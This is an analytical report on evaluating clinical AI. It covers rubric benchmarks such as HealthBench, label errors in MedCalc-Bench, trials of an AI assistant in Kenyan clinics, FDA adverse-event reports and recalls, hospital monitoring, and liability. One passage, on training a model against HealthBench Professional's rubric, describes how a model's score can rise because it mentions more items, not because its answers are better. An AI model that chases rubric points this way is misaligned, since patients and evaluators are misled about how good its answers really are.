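OpenAI released HealthBench, a widely used test of this kind, in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, and the score for an answer is

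$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points from all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{total of the positive points available}}$$

Suppose a user describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and −8 for recommending a drug that could be dangerous. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the drug scores (10 − 8)/15, or 0.13. An answer that only asks how long the pain has lasted scores 5/15, or 0.33, although it could easily be worse for someone having a heart attack. The points set how much each error counts, much like the error weights behind a decision threshold, and they depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the rubric.

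A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its judgements, OpenAI had physicians make the same yes-or-no judgements for 34 widely shared criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. They said "met" 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so these figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36, about the same as among the Glasgow consultants who rated intensive-care patients.

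GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Its F1 score was 0.71, and the physicians' scores against one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one more physician. But an average can hide a grader's mistakes on the clear cases, as with the X-rays that Elangovan and colleagues studied.

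Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the causes of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. They attribute the other 81.8% to the particular case and describe it as mostly disagreement that no recorded feature explains. This somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

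Borgohain and Mariathas's most useful result is that physicians split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out something important. The rate was 13.4% for cases in which medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% for those with neither problem. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that test designers could reduce disagreement by filling in the missing facts. This would help only a little, since these categories explain about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and it would make the test less realistic. Real patients leave things out, and the right response is often to ask for them.

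Developers also use rubrics to train models, which gives them a reason to aim for the criteria. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes an attempt to do this on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. The starting model, Kimi-K2.6, scored 0.503, and most of the points it lost were for leaving out things the rubric asked for. A round of training on these omissions raised the score to 0.601, but some answers got so much worse that the developers discarded the result. They removed boilerplate text from the training examples, tried again, and eventually reached 0.662. It is hard to tell from the score whether patients would be better off with the later answers, because a model can gain points by mentioning more. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, partly for this reason.

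### Wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench

Some questions about free text have a correct answer. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score such as CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe a case of pneumonia is. Having physicians work out thousands of these scores would be expensive, so MedCalc-Bench used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes and ordinary software to calculate the scores, which became the labels.

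In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues audited the 1,047 test labels. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, check each label five times, and flagged the label if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. They flagged 279 labels (26.6%). In one case, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

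A physician checked seven of the flags and agreed with all of them. This is weak evidence, because a sample of seven would contain no wrong flags about half the time even if one flag in ten were wrong. The next step gave stronger evidence. Gemini recalculated the scores without seeing the original labels, and its runs agreed with each other on 887 of them. Of these, 286 either differed from the original label by more than 5% or had no valid answer. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores themselves, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched 37 of the new labels and 10 of the original ones.

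The new labels are clearly better, but about a quarter of them were still wrong in this deliberately difficult sample, assuming the physicians were right. (Only one physician calculated each score, so some of the physicians' answers may be wrong too.)

On the 887 questions, four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels and 16 to 23 percentage points higher after relabelling. Some of that gain could come from other models making the same mistakes as Gemini, but the physicians' check suggests that most of it is real.

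Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on the original labels and one on recalculated labels. On the 50 scores that physicians had calculated, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4% and the other averaged 51.9%. These 50 were chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed on them, so the 13.5-point gap exaggerates the usual effect. The gap was 8.7 points on all 887 questions and about one point on other medical tests. Even so, the copy trained on the original labels had learned some of their mistakes.

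### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Benchmarks can't measure what happens when clinicians use a model with patients. Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, runs GPT-4o in the background. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the model checks it and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave the decision unchanged.

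*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) tested the assistant at 15 of the clinics. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Penda. Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each clinic to get the assistant, and each visit counted towards the group of the clinician who handled it. That gave 20,589 visits with the assistant and 18,990 without. The model also ran silently for the second group, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

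A panel of 108 physicians then read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing that the study involved AI. They rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. GPT-4.1 rated the visits separately. The table covers the main study period.

| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors, physicians' ratings | Reduction in errors, GPT-4.1's ratings | Kappa between physicians |
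|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 46.5% | 0.26 |
| Tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 0.22 |

The low kappas are less of a problem than they look. The physicians didn't know which clinicians had the assistant, so random mistakes in their ratings would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

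A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the assistant wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without it, and the assistant prompted them to fill in missing details. A clinician who asked about a symptom but didn't write it down could get a worse rating than one who did both, even though their patients received the same care. Penda's managers also tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with an unresolved red alert, and told clinicians how they ranked. This was a sensible way to get clinicians to use the tool, but it also encouraged them to write notes that met a language model's criteria. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the model's ratings showed larger improvements than the physicians' did. They cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people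 aim for it.

The ratings also had little connection with how patients said they felt. Physicians found a treatment error in roughly 57% of visits without the assistant and 49% with it, as calculated from the published figures. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% without the assistant and 3.8% with it said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many minor illnesses clear up whatever the treatment, and some errors, such as a needless antibiotic, do harm that the patient won't notice. In addition, about 60% of patients gave no answer.

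Patients' reports have their own biases. Patients who the physicians judged had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). They were presumably satisfied because they had been given something. So a health service that replaced doctors' ratings with patients' satisfaction might reward needless prescriptions.

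Penda's staff reviewed 12 safety reports from the study and found none in which the assistant's advice had caused harm. Two reports involved a death. In both cases the model had raised red alerts, but one patient's clinician was in the group without access, and the other visit took place early on, when the alerts weren't reliably visible.

### The randomised trial that followed

A mostly different team, again including researchers from Penda, then ran a trial with a patient outcome as its main measure. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the assistant, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts decided which patients' treatment had failed within 14 days. Failure included death and symptoms that hadn't cleared up.

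Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the assistant (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the assistant, so the apparent benefit comes entirely from the adjustment. Adjusting was reasonable because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the assistant group and 9% of those in the other group. But the result is weak evidence of benefit because it changes direction under adjustment.

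The doctors' ratings again favoured the assistant. An expert panel read 2,000 sets of notes, and the odds that a treatment plan was appropriate were 1.7 times as high with the assistant as without it. But the groups didn't differ detectably on outcomes closer to what clinicians did: correct antibiotic use, wrongly prescribed malaria drugs, and how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. So the title of NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) overstates the result. The trial supports the claim that the assistant improved clinicians' notes, but leaves open whether it improved their decisions.

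Treatment failure is so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, one of the researchers told Michigan Public. Because the assistant costs about four cents per patient, even a small benefit would justify it. Researchers will probably keep using ratings for this kind of tool, since a study of ratings needs only a few thousand visits. Adding outcomes that don't depend on how well a clinician writes would help, such as whether a patient with a fever had a malaria test before getting malaria drugs.

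The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a less favourable result from a study at sixteen Kenyan clinics, where harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those visits, though follow-up found no patient had been hurt.

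### Harmful advice and harmful omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark that measures potential harm directly. They created 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Language models proposed possible actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and the researchers merged duplicates to get 4,249 actions. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale, which ran from actions that would cause severe harm to actions that would cause severe harm if omitted. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

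The benchmark separates errors of commission, in which a model recommends something harmful, from errors of omission, in which it fails to recommend something the patient needs. One case concerns a woman with advanced skin cancer who has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy drug and wants to keep taking it. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving her the drug again with caution. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. An answer that cancelled the dose but didn't mention the specialist would avoid the error of commission but could still make an error of omission.

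In the 2026 version of the study, Wu and colleagues tested 20 notable language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The automated tests ran in May and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

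The researchers also calculated that doing nothing could cause severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model's advice was therefore better than doing nothing. That is a low standard, since the doctor who asked the question would normally do something.

The omission figures probably overstate the danger to patients whose doctor reads the answer. Another language model graded the answers, and although it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other (kappa 0.80 and 0.78), it was strict, often counting an omission when an answer implied an action without stating it. Many of the missing items were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. But Wu and colleagues are right that omissions are hard to notice, because an incomplete answer can look just like a complete one, and a patient using the same model alone would have no doctor to fill the gaps.

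The benchmark's overall score combines both kinds of error, weighting severe errors 24 times and moderate errors 8 times as heavily as mild ones. The researchers chose these weights because changing them slightly left the ranking of the models stable. That stability isn't a reason to think that patients would weigh the harms this way.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases. The physicians did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but worse than many AI systems working alone. They often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4, and including all of them would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. This fits the earlier trial in which doctors made little use of GPT-4's better answers. However, the rubric rewards completeness, and a busy physician may leave out a step that seems obvious or unimportant, so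 the scores probably overstate how much these omissions weakened the plans.

### Drafts that doctors edit

Many hospitals use language models for paperwork rather than advice. AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a note, and other tools draft the discharge summary that a patient and their regular doctor receive after a hospital visit. The recording or the patient's record is then the reference standard, so reviewers can at least check whether a statement is in it.

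Doctors generally rate language models' summaries well. *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, from Imperial College London, describes a study in which 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 hospital stays without knowing who or what had written them. They approved, with at most minor changes, 92% of the summaries drafted by GPT-4o-mini and 70% of those written by clinicians. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues found that models invented some details and left out others. The errors averaged 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm is possible.

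The evidence on scribes is less favourable, but limited. *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT-4o in critical clinical dimensions* (2026) compared doctors' own notes with notes that ChatGPT-4o wrote from recorded consultations. Blinded reviewers preferred the doctors' notes on important clinical points. The study covered only 20 young patients with knee problems and tested an old model. It compared ratings of quality, so it doesn't give hospitals an error rate they could apply to current scribes.

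Hospitals rely on a doctor to correct a language model's draft before signing it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026, reports results for 117 children in a randomised trial at a children's emergency department. A language model drafted the documents for 58 of the children, and doctors edited 48 of those 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 statements that the record didn't support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

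About 20 known errors remained in the 58 documents. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, a fact missing from the headline. But with only 58 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as one in twenty. Families who received AI-drafted documents understood them as well as other families understood theirs.

Doctors probably caught the invented statements because they remembered the child. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is easier to miss. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either looks normal in a medical document.

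Editing can also remove correct information. JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports on a South Korean study in which raters scored emergency discharge notes out of 5 for completeness. Notes written by physicians alone averaged 4.03, drafts written by a model averaged 4.34, and the same drafts averaged 4.23 after physicians edited them. The edited notes still scored higher than the physicians' own, and some of what the physicians cut may have been unnecessary.

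### Checking the text and the labels

One safeguard is to link each statement in a draft to its source. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the underlying method, which splits a text into single statements and checks each one against the record. This should expose invented statements, because they have no source. It would be less effective against wrongly expanded abbreviations, because the link would lead to an abbreviation that is in the record. It seems simpler to have the software expand only abbreviations on a list the hospital has approved. Researchers could test both measures by repeating the emergency department trial with and without them.

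Another safeguard is to audit a sample. Yesil argues that hospitals should compare the model's unedited drafts with the final documents, because the number of edits doesn't measure what doctors missed. The emergency department trial found the 16 uncorrected abbreviations this way.

The choice of auditors also matters. Before its main study, Penda's own quality team reviewed 99 pieces of advice from an earlier version of the assistant and found none harmful. If 4.2% had been unsafe or inappropriate, the rate the expert panel later found for red alerts, a sample of 99 would almost always have included at least one. The difference may be because the two reviews covered different versions of the assistant and different kinds of advice, but the company's staff may also have been more lenient.

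A second language model can review far more text than doctors can. In Wu and colleagues' tests, having one model check another's advice helped only when the final reviewer was a strong model. A model from a different company also did better than one reviewing its own work. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which is also a weakness of the five Gemini runs in the MedCalc-Bench audit.

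Ye and colleagues had physicians settle the most disputed labels, where their review is likely to correct the most errors per hour. But if GPT-4 and Gemini misread a patient's notes in the same way, their labels agree and no physician sees the case. Physicians would also need to recalculate a random sample of the undisputed labels to estimate how common such errors are.

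## A surgical navigation system and how failures are counted

A hospital can check a discharge summary against the patient's record. Other software leaves less evidence of its mistakes, and the public may learn of a failure only after a patient is harmed and someone files a report or sues. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a possible case involving the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In sinus surgery, those instruments pass close to the eyes, the base of the skull and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, so a wrong position on the screen can be disastrous.

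### Reports about TruDi

Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, had been selling TruDi for about three years when it announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. According to the company, the new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

Before the change, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, mostly in operations where TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients each had a stroke after a major artery was damaged.

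Both stroke patients are suing in Texas and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both, in June 2022 and May 2023. One plaintiff also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. That figure means little unless we know what Acclarent counted as correct. The labels for software that identifies anatomy are usually outlines that experts draw on scans. A small mismatch with an outline might be harmless in the middle of a sinus but dangerous beside an artery.

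Acclarent denies the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use during an operation where something went wrong. It says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI failures, created its entry on the 2022 operation, *Incident 1436* (2026), nearly four years later. The only report it lists is Reuters' article.

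### Why the increase can't settle the cause

Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, while 100 in about four years is roughly 25 a year. That is a large increase, but the number of reports depends on three things:

$$\text{reports} = \text{operations} \times \text{events per operation} \times \text{share of events reported}$$

Only the number of reports is public. The table uses invented figures to show two situations that would each raise that number from 8 to 100.

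| | Before | After, equally dangerous | After, ten times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Events per 100 operations | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Share of events reported | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |

Sales of a fairly new device could easily grow fivefold. Reporting habits can also change, for example when staff pay more attention to a new feature or hear of a lawsuit. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and it warns that reports alone can't establish who or what was to blame.

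It is also unclear which part of TruDi failed. Surgeons were using it to locate their instruments before 2021, and such navigation can go wrong without any machine learning, for instance if the scan is badly aligned with the patient's head. Most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments, whereas the company says the new feature identifies anatomy and plans routes. The new software could still have made the older part less reliable, as one of the lawsuits alleges.

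Integra is therefore right about what the reports can show, but its statement doesn't show that the AI is safe either. The company is better placed than anyone else to find out whether it is, since it presumably knows how many systems hospitals have and which software they run.

The most useful data would be a record of every operation with TruDi, including the software version and any complications. If hospitals installed the update at different times, researchers could compare the two versions over the same period. But if 1 in 1,000 patients suffered a serious injury with the old version, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take more than 20,000 operations with each version. Logs from the injured patients' operations could help sooner. Engineers could compare the position shown on the screen with the site of the injury, then run the same data through the old software to see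 whether the same error occurred.

### The FDA's adverse-event database

The reports about TruDi are in the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. For manufacturers, these are deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The FDA developed the system for hardware such as stents and hip implants.

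Babic and colleagues found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of them. These counts can't show which products are most dangerous, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use a device, and a careful manufacturer may report more. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, and about a third lack a date.

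The categories are also unreliable. Two reports are classified as deaths, but the reporter did not think the device was responsible in either case. A third report is classified as an injury. An analysis of a patient's heart scan missed a problem that later needed urgent treatment, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

Few reports attribute a problem to an algorithm. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. One says that the AI in Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, attaches the wrong labels to parts of the fetus. The manufacturer's owner says the report doesn't indicate a safety issue. Someone looking at an ultrasound can notice a wrong label because it appears next to the anatomy, but no one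 can tell from a risk score alone whether it is wrong.

It may be impossible to say whether a risk score was wrong for a particular patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for someone who turns out to be healthy. The device may not have erred, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Poor calibration shows up only across many patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise argues that clinicians couldn't judge the calibration of the first Epic sepsis model because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. The racial gap in the care-management model would have been equally hard to report as an adverse event.

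A useless model may not lead to reports either. If doctors find that software for sorting urgent cases doesn't help, they will probably ignore it, and nobody has to tell the FDA.

Reports can also make a device look worse than it is. At least 16 reports said that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, but the company has an interest in finding few failures.

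*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for only 36 AI devices, or 5.2% of those it studied. The other devices may work well, but it may also be that hospitals rarely use them or don't notice when they fail.

### Recalls and clinical validation

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because it means that someone has decided the product needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. They found 182 recalls, involving 60 of the devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the stated cause of 109. Some 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. (This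 comparison concerns how early the recalls came, not how often AI devices have them.)

Nearly all the devices reached the market through that route, which the FDA calls 510(k). A manufacturer must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but usually doesn't have to test it prospectively on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

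A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in the raw data. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

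Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled, but much of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't, with wide and overlapping ranges. Whether the product included hardware mattered far more, with recalls affecting 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products.

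Ren and colleagues overstate their result when they call missing information about clinical studies one of the most significant factors in recalls. Their estimate ranges from a 16% lower risk of recall to a risk 3.5 times as high. Together, the two studies suggest that untested devices have more recalls, but they don't establish that testing would have prevented the recalls.

Recalls also depend on someone finding the fault. A model that is wrong about many patients won't be recalled if the hospitals using it don't check it. The case for testing devices on patients therefore rests less on recall statistics than on how little is known about most products. One August 2026 paper is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

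The FDA may also have become less able to find faults itself. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 scientists in a unit that assessed AI devices left or lost their jobs in early 2025. Among other things, the unit checked whether models performed worse over time. The health department says the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product and is still recruiting.

### How many hospitals test their models

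Hospitals can use their own patients' records to test a model without waiting for the FDA. Nong and colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to study how many do. According to MedTech Dive, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 61% of those had evaluated them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* specifies that the 61% had tested accuracy locally, and adds that only 44% had tested for bias. So about a quarter of American hospitals were using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally.

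Even the 61% may be too high, because one person, usually someone in IT, answers for the whole hospital, and a hospital that says it evaluates its models may not evaluate all of them. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which used a later round of the survey, counted a hospital as testing for accuracy only if it had tested most or all of its predictive models. A "yes" also doesn't show whether the test was any good or whether the hospital acted on a bad result.

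Use has grown since then. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Local testing seems to have spread too, though it remained more common in larger and urban hospitals.

Generative AI, which includes language models, has spread much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% the year before. Their study doesn't show how many hospitals had tested these tools. The most common use, in 73% of hospitals, was writing notes from recorded consultations. Many documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, so their errors may never reach MAUDE.

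### Underrating failure or not measuring it

These figures show that many hospitals don't know how often their models fail. It's less clear whether clinical teams underestimate the failure rate, since a hospital can skip local testing because it trusts the vendor or because it has nobody who can do the work. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced health systems tested more than rural hospitals and those serving deprived areas, which suggests a shortage of staff and money at least as much as complacency.

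To show that clinicians underrate failure, researchers would have to ask them how often a model is wrong and compare their answers with its measured error rate. For example, they could have asked staff at Michigan what share of Epic's sepsis alerts were false (the true figure was 88%). Nurses who dealt with those alerts every day might well have guessed too high. They would have found it much harder to estimate how many septic patients the model missed, because it produced no alert for them.

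The claim is more convincing when applied to the managers who buy models. A hospital that relies on an untested model is acting as if the vendor's figures apply to its own patients, whatever its staff believe. That assumption was badly wrong for Epic's first sepsis model.

*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a March 2026 Duke University paper by Joyce, Economou and Silcox, gives several reasons why failures stay hidden even when staff are conscientious. Patients and families are often the first to notice that care has gone wrong, but they usually can't see that a model was involved. Clinicians may not know that a familiar program now contains AI. Vendors update software frequently, and each update can introduce new errors. Some incidents are recorded as ordinary human mistakes.

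Duke's hospitals have added an AI flag to the form staff use to report safety problems. When someone ticks it, a clinician with AI expertise and the people responsible for the tool join the usual review. This adds little work and seems sensible, but the paper gives no figures on how many errors it catches. The flag also can't help when nobody notices a problem.

### Monitoring a model after deployment

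To find errors that nobody reports, a hospital has to collect data on all the model's outputs, including those that seemed fine at the time, and make someone responsible for reviewing the data. Joyce and colleagues recommend an inventory of every clinical AI tool, with a named person accountable for each. At Duke, each tool has a clinical owner and a model owner. Hospitals need to reassign these roles when people leave to keep the inventory accurate.

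For each output, the software should automatically record:

- the model's version, the time and the decision threshold
- the output itself, and who saw it
- what the clinician did next, including any override, meaning a decision to reject the output
- the patient's later diagnosis or outcome, once known

Recording the version would allow a before-and-after comparison for a system like TruDi. Overrides are useful because they don't depend on staff taking the time to complain, but the override rate is ambiguous by itself. If clinicians reject 90% of alerts, the model may be poor or the staff may have stopped reading them. If they reject almost none, the model may be excellent or they may be accepting whatever it produces. The hospital therefore has to check a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs against what happened to the patients. It should also look for missed cases among patients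 the model didn't flag.

The hospital should decide before deployment what result would make it intervene. Suppose a sepsis model produces 400 alerts a month, of which 20%, or 80, are normally correct. Chance alone would reduce the number of correct alerts below 60 in only about one month in 200. If the share of correct alerts fell to 12%, as at Michigan, the hospital could expect 48 a month, and the count would be below 60 in about 96% of months. Fewer than 60 correct alerts is therefore a reasonable trigger for a review, but not proof of failure, because sepsis may have become rarer or the hospital may have changed how it diagnoses it.

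Statistics are much less useful for rare disasters. A hospital that has used a navigation system in 300 operations without a serious injury can be 95% confident only that the injury rate is below about 1%, and a rate close to 1% would be appalling for sinus surgery. One credible report of a badly misplaced instrument should be enough to stop using this kind of device until someone has checked the logs.

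Somebody on duty needs the authority to switch the model off, and staff need to know how to work without it. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute workflow in advance. Switching off a useful model can harm patients, as can leaving a faulty one running, so the criteria for switching it off should take both harms into account. When the vendor releases a new version, the hospital can first run it in a silent trial alongside the old one.

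Many small hospitals couldn't do all this alone. Vendors could build the logging into their products, and hospitals could pool their results. In August 2026, ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, extended its reporting network to cover AI errors. This could bring in reports about tools that the FDA doesn't regulate, though voluntary reports still depend on someone noticing a problem. The American College of Radiology's registry, which Joyce and colleagues describe, automatically collects outcome data on certain imaging tools from participating hospitals and sends each hospital an analysis of its own results. Data from many hospitals can also reveal a drop in performance sooner than data from one.

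## Who is liable when a clinical model is wrong

Even when a hospital traces an injury to a model's output, the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame the others. American courts have decided few cases that would help settle who pays. One of the closest cases involves Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old who died in Alabama in 2015, less than three weeks after a clinic told him that his heart tests were normal.

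### A normal result

In the Alabama Supreme Court case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, Sampson's father had died of an inherited heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had it too. A clinic had licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. The clinic's staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software used fixed protocols to mark each result as normal or abnormal. The software wasn't a machine-learning model, but courts so far don't seem to treat the two kinds of software differently.

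The software put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. A family doctor who co-owned the clinic read Sampson's electrocardiogram as normal and reviewed the report. The doctor testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. A nurse practitioner then went through the report with Sampson. According to his mother, Sampson asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

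His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise.

### The doctors and the clinic

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and caused the injury by doing so. For a doctor, the standard has traditionally been what other doctors in the same specialty would have done. In Sampson's case, the question is whether a careful family doctor who knew about the father's death would have accepted the normal report or sent Sampson to a cardiologist.

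No court had answered that question when the case reached the Alabama Supreme Court in 2023. The court revived the negligence claim against the doctors and the clinic only because the defendants had never asked the lower court to dismiss it. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) says the claim could proceed because of the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's output, which makes the ruling sound more informative than it was.

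The standard of care is also changing. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, moved from customary practice towards a broader idea of reasonable care, according to Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025). If most radiologists come to use a model that clearly helps, a radiologist who works without it may be negligent. Until then, doctors can face blame for relying too much on a model or for ignoring one their colleagues use.

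A hospital or clinic can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own. Mello and Guha describe a case in which patients accused an Atlanta hospital of failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. By the same logic, a patient might argue that a hospital was careless to run a sepsis model without testing it locally, especially since most hospitals that use predictive models say they test them.

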